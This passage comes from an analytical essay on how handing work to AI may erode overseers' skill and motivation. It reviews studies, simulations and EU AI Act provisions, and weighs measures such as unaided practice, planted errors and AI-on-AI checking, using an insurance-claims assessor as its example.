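Comparing experts with novices does not show what happens when an expert stops practising. Very experienced radiologists have read more mammograms, but they may also be more confident, trust AI less, or belong to the minority who were good enough to stay in the job. An assessor who stops deciding claims may lose some of what made her good at catching errors without becoming a novice again, and these studies don't show how much she would lose.

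### Whether overseeing is a separate skill

Newman and colleagues' survey gives some support to the rival view that overseeing is a skill of its own. Of the developers who compared reviewing before and after AI, 71% said they now focused more on higher-level matters such as a program's design and purpose, and 14% disagreed. If AI reliably handles small faults, a reviewer might not need to be good at finding them.

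Stronger support comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations had a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Managers did slightly better than software engineers. People can evidently direct an AI's coding fairly well without being professional programmers. The managers' result may mean that experience supervising people carries over to supervising agents, but managers may also just be more likely to tell the agent when they get what they want, which counted as evidence of success.

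Knowledge of the subject mattered more than occupation. People who seemed to be novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for everyone at intermediate level or above. When a session ran into trouble, novices still reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices also abandoned 19% of troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

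Part of this pattern may come from how Anthropic measured expertise. An AI model rated each user from the transcript, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. Users who spotted mistakes were therefore more likely to count as experts. A session could also count as a success despite containing an error that nobody noticed, which is the kind of failure that matters for oversight.

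In Anthropic's own example, an accountant who has never used Python, a programming language, asks Claude for a script to reconcile accounts. She doesn't need to be able to write the script, because she knows exactly which rules it must follow and catches the unusual case it gets wrong at the end of the month. But she presumably learned about such cases by reconciling accounts herself, and a successor who has only ever run the script will have had less chance to learn them. The rival view therefore seems right about the technical skill of carrying out a task, but weaker about knowledge of the subject, which people often acquire by doing the work.

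Kessel and Wickens (1982) tested this more directly, long before modern AI. In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, they had 18 people either control a moving display by hand or watch an automatic system control it. Participants had to detect occasional changes in how the system responded, and did so faster and more accurately when they were in control. People who had first practised controlling the system were also better at detecting changes when they later only monitored it. Practice at monitoring gave no such benefit to people who later controlled it.

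The benefit of manual practice for later monitoring matters more here than the advantage of being in control. Someone operating the controls can feel the system responding differently, and Kessel and Wickens, in *The Internal Model*, had already set out to separate this physical feedback from what people could see. An assessor gets no such feedback. Participants who had moved on to monitoring didn't get it either, but they still did better if they had practised by hand. They seem to have gained some familiarity with how the system normally behaves.

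Not all the research from that period agrees. A review by MITRE, an American research organisation, describes earlier experiments in which people seemed to detect failures better under automatic control than while flying manually. This might be because flying by hand takes up attention that someone who is only monitoring can give to the instruments. Hands-on experience could then help people detect failures later, even if doing the task makes them harder to detect at the time.

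None of these studies measured how well the same people caught an AI's errors before and after they stopped doing the work by hand. Kessel and Wickens come closest, but their participants tracked a simple display for a short time. The experiment compared people who had practised by hand with people who had not, and didn't test whether the benefit fades once the practice stops. Their result therefore applies better to the assessor's successor, who never decided a claim himself, than to the assessor, who decided claims for ten years.

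## How the decline could feed itself

Suppose the insurer's AI still leaves one storm claim in five for an assessor to decide by hand, and a manager proposes automating those too. An assessor who decides such claims every week might object, because she knows how they go wrong and cares when they do. An assessor who has spent three years approving summaries may see no reason to object. If the AI then took over the remaining claims, she would have even less contact with the work and be less likely to object to the next proposal. Delegation would lead to more delegation, as link 4 of the argument supposes.

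Falling competence could also drive the loop. As the assessor gets worse at deciding claims, the AI looks better by comparison, so it makes sense to hand more claims over to it.

Delegation can also grow without a loop, because firms hand over more work as AI gets cheaper and better, whatever their staff care about. To detect a loop, researchers would have to show that people who had lost more contact with the work went on to delegate more than colleagues who had the same AI at the same price. Existing studies provide only conflicting hints. In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, people with experience of AI wanted to delegate more, but most participants in Köbis and colleagues' die-roll experiment did not want to delegate again.

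### A simulated landscape

The equivalent loop for nature is that people who care less about it protect less of it, and so have less of it to experience. *An agent-based model of the extinction of experience* (Reintgen Kamphuisen, Joye and Bolderdijk, 2025) simulates this loop with 100 people ("agents") who move around a grid of 800 squares, some green and the rest grey. Each agent has a score from 0 to 6 for its connection to nature, and the average score starts at 4.88.

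In each round, an agent that lands on a green square has a 10% chance of gaining 0.148 points, and one that lands on a grey square has a 10% chance of losing 0.05. Agents with higher scores are more likely to head for the nearest green square. Once per run, an agent with a score above 5 can turn a grey square green, and an agent whose score has dropped to zero can turn a green square grey. These are the average results of 30 runs of 10,000 rounds:

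| Green space at the start | Green space at the end | Connection at the end (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 12.7% | 0.08 |
| 20% | 18.8% | 0.46 |
| 25% | 30.0% | 4.47 |
| 30% | 36.0% | 5.61 |

Below about 23% green space, connection collapses. Above about 25%, it stays high or grows, and the green space expands.

These percentages are a poor guide to real towns, because the threshold depends heavily on how fast people's connection fades without nature, and Reintgen Kamphuisen and colleagues had no data on that rate. If agents lose 0.03 points at a time, 12% green space is enough to prevent the collapse, but if they lose 0.07, even 40% is too little. With the default values, an agent has to spend about a quarter of its rounds on green squares to keep its connection from declining overall, which probably explains much of where the threshold falls.

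The feedback from caring to nature is also weak in this simulation. Each agent can remove only one square, so all 100 together can destroy at most 12.5% of the grid. In the runs that started with 20% green space, the agents lost nearly all their connection to nature while nearly all the green space remained. The simulation therefore shows how caring could collapse suddenly, but it shows much less about how that collapse would destroy the remaining nature.

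### An illustration with invented numbers

A much smaller model makes it easier to see where such a threshold comes from. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. C is how much a team of assessors cares about its claims, and E is the share of claims it decides by hand. Both run from 0 to 1, and each period they change as follows:

- new C = C + 0.5 × (E − C)
- new E = E + 0.2 × (C − 0.4)

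C moves halfway towards E, so a team that does little by hand comes to care little. The team takes work back from the AI when C is above 0.4 and hands over more when C is below 0.4. Two teams both start with C at 0.6, and one decides 30% of its claims by hand while the other decides 35%.

| Period | Team A: C | Team A: E | Team B: C | Team B: E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.350 |
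| 1 | 0.450 | 0.340 | 0.475 | 0.390 |
| 2 | 0.395 | 0.350 | 0.433 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.419 | 0.412 |
| 4 | 0.361 | 0.344 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

After that, both of team A's numbers keep falling, and by period 18 it decides nothing by hand. Team B's numbers rise until it decides every claim by hand, in period 30. For teams that start with C at 0.6, the dividing line is about E = 0.339, so a difference of one percentage point in hand work can determine whether a team's numbers rise or fall.

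Team A's hand work rises at first because the team still cares enough to take claims back. But its concern is already falling towards its low level of hand work, and drops below 0.4 before hand work catches up. A manager who tracked only the share of claims decided by hand would see two periods of improvement. The green space in the simulation also rose briefly in every condition, including those that ended in collapse.

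The threshold comes from the rule for E, which keeps changing hand work as long as C differs from 0.4. Once both numbers have dropped below 0.4, nothing raises them again. Suppose instead that each level of concern corresponds to a particular share of hand work, say 0.2 plus half of C, and that E moves a fifth of the way towards that share each period. Less hand work still reduces concern, and less concern still reduces hand work, but both teams now settle at 0.4, so this kind of loop doesn't always produce a runaway decline.

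Nobody has measured how quickly concern follows hand work in the case of AI, or how strongly concern affects what people delegate. We also do not know whether anything like the 0.4 exists.

### When skill drives the loop

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models the version of the loop that works through competence. In the model, a person's skill grows with practice and fades with delegation. If the person always delegates the same share of the work, skill settles at the same level wherever it started. At the decay rate used in the paper's main charts, someone who always delegates half the work ends up with a third of full skill.

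The result changes if people delegate more when the AI outperforms them and less when it does not. They then end up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and total delegation, depending on their starting skill and reliance on AI. With a better AI, more people end up with no skill. The problem also takes longer to show, because people using AI do better work at first and only later do worse than they would have without it.

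Huang and Vishnoi do not fit their model to real people, and they assume that anyone who keeps practising eventually becomes perfect at the task and overtakes the AI. Where AI already does a task better than any person can, the finished work would never get worse, and the only loss would be in people's ability to do or check it by themselves.

Park, Kim and Han (2026) do fit a similar model to data in *The enrichment paradox*. In their simulations, human capability collapses once AI reaches about 85% of expert performance, a level GPT-4 reached in March 2023 by their measure. But the data are evidence only about how fast skill declines, and weak evidence even for that. Park and colleagues took a single figure from each of four studies, including the fall in detection at the Polish clinics, which may have had other causes. They also fitted part of the model to school mathematics scores in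 15 countries, using internet access as a proxy for delegation. They describe the 85% threshold as an untested hypothesis.

### An accounting firm that lost a skill

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm in Northern Europe. In 2008 the firm adopted software that calculated how its clients' buildings, vehicles and machines lost value over time, and prepared the tax reports. It worked so well that the accountants stopped checking the reports and pasted the software's suggested answers into their replies to the tax office. Managers also relaxed, making one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and only encouraging the others to attend outside training. One accountant recalled tuning out during internal training because the software already did everything, which looks like a loss of orientation as well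 as skill.

In 2015 the managers dropped the software to simplify the firm's IT, and the one designated expert left soon afterwards. Within months, clients and the tax office were asking about figures that did not match. The software had always automatically made an adjustment that the accountants did not know was needed. The accountants pleaded for the automation to come back. We would expect this from the loop, although the extra work alone was reason enough to ask. The managers refused and made training compulsory, and by mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly recovering.

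Only four of the interviewees had lost the skill themselves, and they were describing events from memory. The software also did nearly everything from the start, so there was little left to delegate. Over the seven years, neglect grew instead, among both the accountants and the managers who could have stopped it.

### Buying work from outside

Firms and governments had similar problems with contractors long before AI. Scholars of public administration call one of these the smart-buyer problem. A government that pays a contractor to build its roads still needs engineers who can specify a road, choose a builder and recognise bad work. If those engineers leave because they no longer build anything, the government has to trust the builder's account of the work or pay another contractor to check it.

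PolicyBristol's *A consultancy habit?* (2021) summarises a study of 120 hospital trusts in England's National Health Service over four years. Trusts that had used management consultants heavily went on to use them more, even though consultant use was associated with 3.5% to 8% lower efficiency, depending on the measure. A minority of trusts became more efficient.

A loop would produce this pattern, but the study does not show that the trusts had lost the ability to manage themselves. The trusts that used consultants most had relatively more managers than the others. The researchers suggest that the consultants' status, marketing and close relationships with clients may explain why trusts kept using them. If they are right, a firm might keep extending its use of AI because the technology is prestigious and well marketed, even while its staff can still do the work.

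Firms can keep their knowledge of the parts they buy, as aircraft engine makers have done. Prencipe (2000), in *Breadth and Depth of Technological Capabilities in Complex Product Systems*, found that these firms maintain broad and deep expertise in engine control systems so that they can still fit the whole engine together. Brusoni and colleagues (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, argue that such firms need to know about more than the parts they make in order to coordinate their suppliers, because some of the technologies they rely on develop faster than others and parts can affect each other in ways nobody predicted.

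An insurer has less reason to pay for such knowledge. A badly integrated engine hurts its maker, but a wrongly refused claim mostly hurts the policyholder and may even save the insurer money. The insurer may also find it harder to buy the knowledge back than the accounting firm, which could call in consultants from the software's supplier who understood the tax rules and traced the error. The developer of a general-purpose AI model may employ nobody who knows how to assess a damaged roof.

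### Workers who never saw the task done by hand

Staff turnover can keep the decline going even if nobody becomes less concerned. Suppose the assessor always phoned policyholders before refusing a claim, and the AI refuses without phoning. She notices the missing step, but her successor, who has only ever seen the AI's decisions, assumes that refusing without a call is normal.

Something like this happened at the accounting firm. When the head of the unit asked an accountant where certain numbers in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the software's report.

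A shifted baseline could also reduce demand for hands-on work. Soga and Gaston suggest that people who think little contact with nature is normal may ask for less of it. Similarly, new assessors might never ask to see the full files, because nobody they know has worked from them.

In Park and colleagues' simulation, newcomers start at the current average level of capability, so each cohort begins lower than the one before. When the researchers instead gave all newcomers the same fixed starting level, capability still declined, but more slowly. Good training might therefore delay the loss without preventing it, if newcomers then delegate as much as everyone else.

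A firm will see the shift in its records only if it keeps checking decisions against something other than the AI. An insurer might score its assessors by how often they agree with the system, and judge the system by how often the assessors approve its decisions. After a few years, high agreement would no longer indicate that the decisions were right.

The new baseline may also be better than the old one. If the old team wrongly refused three claims in a hundred and the AI wrongly refuses one, newcomers who expect the AI's error rate have a higher standard than the old team did. The danger is limited to what the AI does worse or leaves out, such as the phone call.

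### What could stop the loop

Visible failures can stop the decline, because an outage forces people to do the work themselves. Park and colleagues simulated an AI at 90% of expert performance and found that average human capability, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.127 if the AI never failed and 0.346 if it was unavailable a quarter of the time. The second figure is much higher, but it is still only about a third of full capability, and it requires a very unreliable system. A wrong answer is less useful than an outage because somebody has to notice the error. At the accounting firm, the errors went unnoticed until clients and the tax office, who had their own reasons to examine the figures, found them.

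Liability seems to work only when somebody is likely to find the error. The accountants were legally responsible for their clients' reports throughout the seven years they submitted them unchecked. They relearned the task once clients complained and the firm faced possible sanctions. Even a strict liability law would put little pressure on an insurer whose policyholders rarely appeal.

Competition could slow the decline or speed it up. Customers may leave a firm that makes mistakes, and one client of the accounting firm asked how it could trust the figures. But customers can judge price more easily than the quality of checking, so a firm that spends less on checking may win business for years before its errors become known.

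People may also keep doing a task themselves because they like it. In the simulated landscape, agents that could seek out green squares needed less green space to avoid the collapse. Similarly, a programmer might insist on writing the interesting parts of a program by hand, if the employer allows it. This protects the work people enjoy, but not the routine files that build familiarity.

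## Ways to keep overseers practised and engaged

The accountants in Northern Europe relearned their job only after the software was gone and clients had complained. An insurer that wants its assessors to remain able to check its AI has to act sooner, while the system works well and practice seems a waste of time. The available measures address different steps by which delegation could weaken oversight.

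| Measure | Link | What it should preserve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular work without the AI | 1 | Familiarity and competence | Slower or worse results |
| Simulators and old cases | 2 | Competence | Staff time |
| Less automation during training | 2 | Competence in beginners | Slower work, mentors' time |
| Leaving people goals and key decisions | 1 and 2 | Concern | Slower decisions |
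| Contact with the people affected | 2 | Concern | Staff time, privacy |
| Planted errors | 3 | Attention | Staff time, false alarms |
| Changes to the interface | 3 | Attention and motivation | Design work |
| Unaided tests before further automation | 4 | A reason to stop delegating | Delay |

Several of these are proposals that nobody seems to have tested on people who oversee AI.

### Regular work without the AI

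Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system for distributing tasks should sometimes give people work it would otherwise give to an AI, purely to maintain their skills. They call this introducing "minor inefficiencies". They also suggest having experts write out the reasons for their judgements, or write a "pre-mortem" describing how a decision might turn out to be wrong. For example, an insurer could send its assessor every twentieth claim without the AI's recommendation and ask her to explain her decision in a paragraph.

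The evidence for having overseers handle some claims by hand is indirect. Skills fade more slowly when people use them occasionally, and Kessel and Wickens found that people who had practised a task by hand were better at monitoring it later. But nobody knows how many claims a month would be enough, and a sample of one in twenty would seldom include a suspicious invoice.

The World Economic Forum article recommends that employers require such practice, just as pilots "must regularly fly without autopilot". That overstates the rules for everyday flights. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to promote hand flying in suitable conditions, but did not require it. Few of the pilots in the simulator study practised hand flying, and the developers in METR's study avoided working without AI even for pay. The article therefore seems right that employers should not rely on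 people to practise voluntarily.

The same pilots show why it matters which skills overseers practise. They had mostly kept their hand-flying skills but had trouble with navigation, which a rule about hand flying would not have protected. Similarly, an assessor should spend her practice time deciding whether a storm caused the damage, and leave the forms to the AI.

Simulators let people practise rare failures without harming anyone. The assessor could practise just as safely by deciding ten closed claims a month, including some that the firm got wrong, and then finding out how each one ended. This would take a day or so of her time. However, Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate unknown faults, and the pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others. Nothing is at stake in old claims, so deciding them may also do little to keep her concerned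 about outcomes.

Employers may be reluctant to pay for any of this. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm whose AI outperforms its workers. Keeping a worker actively involved lowers output now but preserves a skill that the firm may need if the AI fails. The worker can also take that skill to another employer. In the standard economic theory of training, workers therefore pay for general skills by accepting lower wages while they learn. The firm shares the cost only of skills that are useful to no other employer. Judging storm damage is useful to every insurer, so each has a reason to leave the training to competitors.

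### What practice could cost patients

Practising without AI on real cases does harm if the AI would have handled them better. In randomised trials of colonoscopy, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about eight percentage points. Suppose a trainee gains the same amount from AI and does 40 of her 200 colonoscopies a year without it. In about three patients a year (40 × 0.08 = 3.2), she would find no adenoma when she would have found one with AI.

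The practice could make up for this loss in two ways. First, it could keep her unaided detection rate from falling by six points, the fall seen in Poland. That would offset the loss after about 53 examinations in which the AI is unavailable, but few clinics would have that many in a year. Second, it could also make her better at finding what the AI misses, in which case an improvement of two points in her other 160 examinations would offset the loss.

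The calculation is far more favourable over a career. Three years of such training would result in about ten fewer detections. If she then performs 6,000 colonoscopies with AI, an improvement of less than a fifth of a percentage point in her detection rate would make up for them. That is a good reason to require more unaided practice from learners than from doctors close to retirement. However, the patients who miss out on those detections are not the ones who benefit later, and nobody has measured whether unaided practice produces even this small improvement.

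The eight-point gain is also an average, and the trainee's gain could differ. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so their patients would have lost nothing from unaided practice. Most adenomas never become cancer, so missing one is less serious than it sounds.

A clinic might give a trainee unaided practice and still keep most of the AI's benefit by having her search a stretch of bowel on her own, then switch on the AI and search it again. This would make the examination longer for the patient. The trainee might also search less carefully if she knows the AI will follow, so the clinic should record what she finds before she switches it on.

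### Training beginners with less automation

Beginners need to acquire a skill before they can maintain it. *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* (2024) studied training in manufacturing, where operators may have to take over from an automated system and look for defects themselves. Using partly automated AI during training led to better skill acquisition, motivation and engagement. Few studies of AI and skill also measure motivation and engagement. But trainees can find an exercise engaging without caring much about the people who buy the product. The experiment also predates today's agents, which leave trainees far less to do.

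A related approach is to have the AI give hints. In the Turkish school experiment, this avoided most or all of the harm that plain chat did to learning, but students given hints did not learn measurably more than students without AI.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that the system that assigns tasks should also track what each junior can do. It would give juniors tasks just beyond their current ability, with templates or partial drafts from an AI, and withdraw this help as they improve. They prefer this to having juniors watch an AI at work. The assessor's successor might at first receive a list of the relevant policy clauses with the photographs and the invoice, and decide the claim himself. Later he would receive only the photographs and the invoice. The firm would have to test him occasionally without AI, because his assisted work would not show when to withdraw the help.

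Proposals in medicine go further and reserve some tasks for people. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, sort a trainee's tasks into four groups:

- Non-Negotiable tasks are ones that trainees learn from human experts and not from AI, because they need human judgement or because automating them would do too much damage to the trainee's development.
- Aid tasks are ones in which AI supports the trainee's own reasoning.
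- Complement tasks are ones in which a trainee who already has the expertise uses AI to go beyond what either could do alone.
- Substitute tasks are ones that AI does because the trainee does not yet know enough to do or check them.

The framework is theoretical, and it relies on trainees to judge which group each task belongs to. Tsim and colleagues themselves cite evidence that beginners judge their own ability badly. In one study of 157 first-year medical students working with virtual patients, 95% to 98% overestimated their performance. In another, with 80 teams working on simulated cases, teachers rated diagnostic accuracy at 23% to 74%, while the students' confidence ranged from 71% to 86%. A supervisor should therefore sort the tasks at first. Someone other than the trainee also has to check the Substitute tasks, because by definition the trainee can't.

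Rousse and Scapini likewise want to rebuild apprenticeship partly with AI, guided by human mentors, and they call their proposal exploratory. Both proposals need experienced people with time to teach. Mentors in Google Summer of Code were already spending some of that time checking AI-generated contributions instead.

### Giving people a reason to care

An assessor could complete every practice file and still not care how the claims turn out. In one experiment, people did more towards goals they had written themselves, so she might care more if some of the decisions were left to her. For example, she and her colleagues could decide which policyholders must get a phone call before a refusal, and keep the final decision on the hardest claims.

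Rousse and Scapini's account of expertise suggests why this might work. They use Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's model, in which beginners follow rules and become more emotionally involved in the outcome once they start choosing their own plan for handling a situation. Someone who only approves an AI's plan would miss that step. The model has prominent critics, and its claim about emotion is not evidence that giving people back a few decisions would make them care again once they have stopped.

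Contact with the people affected might also help. The university tutors in Faas and colleagues' study saw helping students as the point of their job, and felt cut off from them while reviewing the AI assistant's conversations. The researchers let tutors message a student about an error, but this did little to make the tutors feel more connected, probably because the students were anonymous and could not reply. Real conversations would take longer and give tutors more access to what individual students had written in private.

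No study seems to have tested whether such contact makes overseers check more carefully. An insurer could test this cheaply by having a randomly chosen half of its assessors each phone one policyholder a week, then comparing how many wrong refusals the two groups reopen. The other group would need an equally sociable task, as in the Brisbane study of nature and conservation.

### Planted errors

Even skilled people who care can stop paying close attention, partly because errors are rare. Many airports deal with this by using software that inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screeners whether they noticed.

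An insurer could do the same. If its assessor reviews 400 decisions a month and one in a hundred is wrong, she sees four errors. Planting another 12 would raise the share of errors to about 4%. The insurer could also use the planted errors to measure her performance, which it cannot do with genuine errors because nobody knows how many she missed. After a year and 144 planted errors, it could estimate the share she catches to within about eight percentage points.

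Making errors more frequent should help people notice them. But the AI studies that planted errors, such as the test of Claude Code's permission requests, mostly did so to measure how many errors people caught. Their results don't show whether a year of such tests would have made people better at catching them.

The method can also fail if staff learn to recognise the planted errors, or if they reject correct decisions more often because they expect a trap. The firm can plant only errors that somebody has thought of. It must also intercept every planted refusal that an assessor approves, or a real policyholder will receive it. An assessor who suspects that any odd claim is a test may start to focus on her score and think less about the people making the claims.

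### Changing the interface

Tomašev and colleagues propose "cognitive friction", which means deliberately making approval harder, for example by requiring an overseer to write a justification before accepting a decision. They would reserve it for important tasks and cases where the system is uncertain, because people who face it too often stop thinking about the requests and approve them out of habit. But Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that AI models can be confident and wrong. Those errors would pass with no friction, which is one argument for adding friction to some cases at random.

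Faas and colleagues are among the few who have tried changing the interface of a real oversight job. After observing eight tutors for two months, they gave the tutors six new interface features and observed them for about three more weeks.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Tutors valued the control and found the work less monotonous, though still repetitive |
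| Sharing interesting conversations with other tutors | Created a sense of community |
| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Valued, but too infrequent |
| A change to the AI based on the tutors' feedback | Made the purpose clearer, but happened only once |
| Saving conversations for later | Little used as intended, though one tutor used it to prepare discussions with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Helped tutors correct specific errors, but did little for their connection to students |

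Seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery after the changes, and the other reported no difference. Seven rated the work as no more sociable than before, or less so, although the tutors praised the sharing feature. Faas and colleagues suspect that the feature made them notice what had been missing. With so few people, no comparison group and a busy end of term, these ratings are only tentative evidence. The study also did not measure whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes.

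The most popular feature, letting tutors choose which conversations to review, might even have made oversight worse. Tutors who choose stimulating conversations will review fewer dull ones, which may also contain errors. An employer could let people choose half of their cases and assign the other half at random.

Two problems remained after every change. The tutors still doubted that their feedback affected the assistant, and Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for this if an overseer's corrections aren't connected to the system's behaviour. The insurer would have to act on its assessors' corrections and tell them what had changed. The tutors also contradicted one another, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave.

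### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, applies them from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. These rules probably would not cover the storm-claims assessor, because the insurance uses the Act lists as high-risk concern life and health insurance.

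Article 14 is mainly about how companies design their systems. Under the text that the European Commission publishes, a provider must supply a high-risk system in a form that enables overseers to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
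- interrupt it safely.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises Article 14's requirements as things that overseers should be able to do, but the provider's duty is to make those things possible. A clear display, a warning about over-reliance and a stop button could largely meet that duty, even if the overseer had not done the underlying work for three years. For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires two competent people to confirm each match separately, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This adds a second check but does not keep either person in practice at the underlying work.

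Article 26 is more promising, because it applies to the organisation that uses the system and requires it to choose competent, trained overseers. One could argue that an overseer whose skill has faded no longer has "the necessary competence", so an employer that lets this happen is in breach. But the article does not mention maintaining competence, and the European Commission's text leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for oversight, so an employer could reasonably conclude that unaided practice is optional.

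Neither article mentions motivation or regular practice, and the 2026 amendments did not change this. The amendments also weakened the related duty in Article 4 on AI literacy, although knowing about AI would not help an overseer much with a collapsed ceiling. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff were literate in AI. They now have to take measures to support that literacy, but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

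Under the amended Act, the Commission is to write guidelines on several provisions, including Article 26. These could say that competence requires regular unaided work, or at least regular testing. The World Economic Forum article calls for rules that require a demonstrated ability to override the system. Planted errors and unaided tests could measure this ability. An employer could also hold such tests before it automates more work, and postpone the change if too few people pass. Managers might take poor results as a reason to automate faster, so the rule would have to state in advance what happens if too few pass.

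### The case for letting AI do the checking

Keeping overseers practised and engaged may be wasted effort if AI checks AI better than people do. *Managing the Human Fallback* cites a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments in which people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was stronger. An insurer could buy a second AI to check the first, much as Anthropic automated most of Claude Code's permission checks, and give its assessors more useful work. The objection is even stronger in medicine, because doctors miss some patients' growths when they practise without AI.

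One reply is that two AI systems may fail together. Tomašev and colleagues warn that heavy dependence on a few underlying models could create a single point of failure. Suppose an AI decides 1,000 claims and gets ten wrong, and an AI checker misses one error in ten. If the two systems err independently, about one wrong decision gets through. If half the errors come from a flaw the checker shares, and it misses all of those and one in ten of the rest, between five and six get through. A human assessor who caught three in ten of the remaining errors would then be worth having, despite being a much worse checker overall.

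An AI checker from another developer might offer some of the same protection as human overseers at a lower price. Human overseers add protection only if they make different mistakes from the AI, which requires judgement they did not get from it. Faas and colleagues raise this concern about the tutors in their study, several of whom liked the oversight work because they learned from the assistant's conversations. An overseer is less likely to notice the system's mistakes the more she has learned the subject from it.

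Another reply is that some checking involves values. An AI can apply a standard consistently, but someone has to decide how many honest policyholders should wait longer so that the firm catches one more fraud, and answer for that decision. The tutors' contradictory feedback shows what happens when nobody takes responsibility for setting a standard. This is a convincing reason to keep people in charge of the standard, but a weaker one for keeping hundreds of assessors practised at reading invoices. Whoever sets the standard should still know enough real cases to understand how it affects people.

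The hardest question for the objection is how the insurer knows that the AI checker is better. Sometimes later events reveal an error, as when a patient develops cancer soon after a clear colonoscopy. But a wrongly refused claim may go undetected if the policyholder doesn't appeal, so someone has to decide a sample of claims independently and compare the results. Reviewing only the claims on which the two systems disagree would take less work, but it would miss the errors they share, so the sample must also include random claims.

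This requires far fewer people than checking everything, but they need far more skill. The objection is therefore a good argument against giving every assessor a little practice in the hope that she will catch what the AI misses, at least where good automated checks exist, but not against keeping a small team that decides claims for a living. Such a team will often be wrong when it disagrees with a very accurate AI, but its members can spend a day on a single claim, phone the policyholder and inspect the ceiling.
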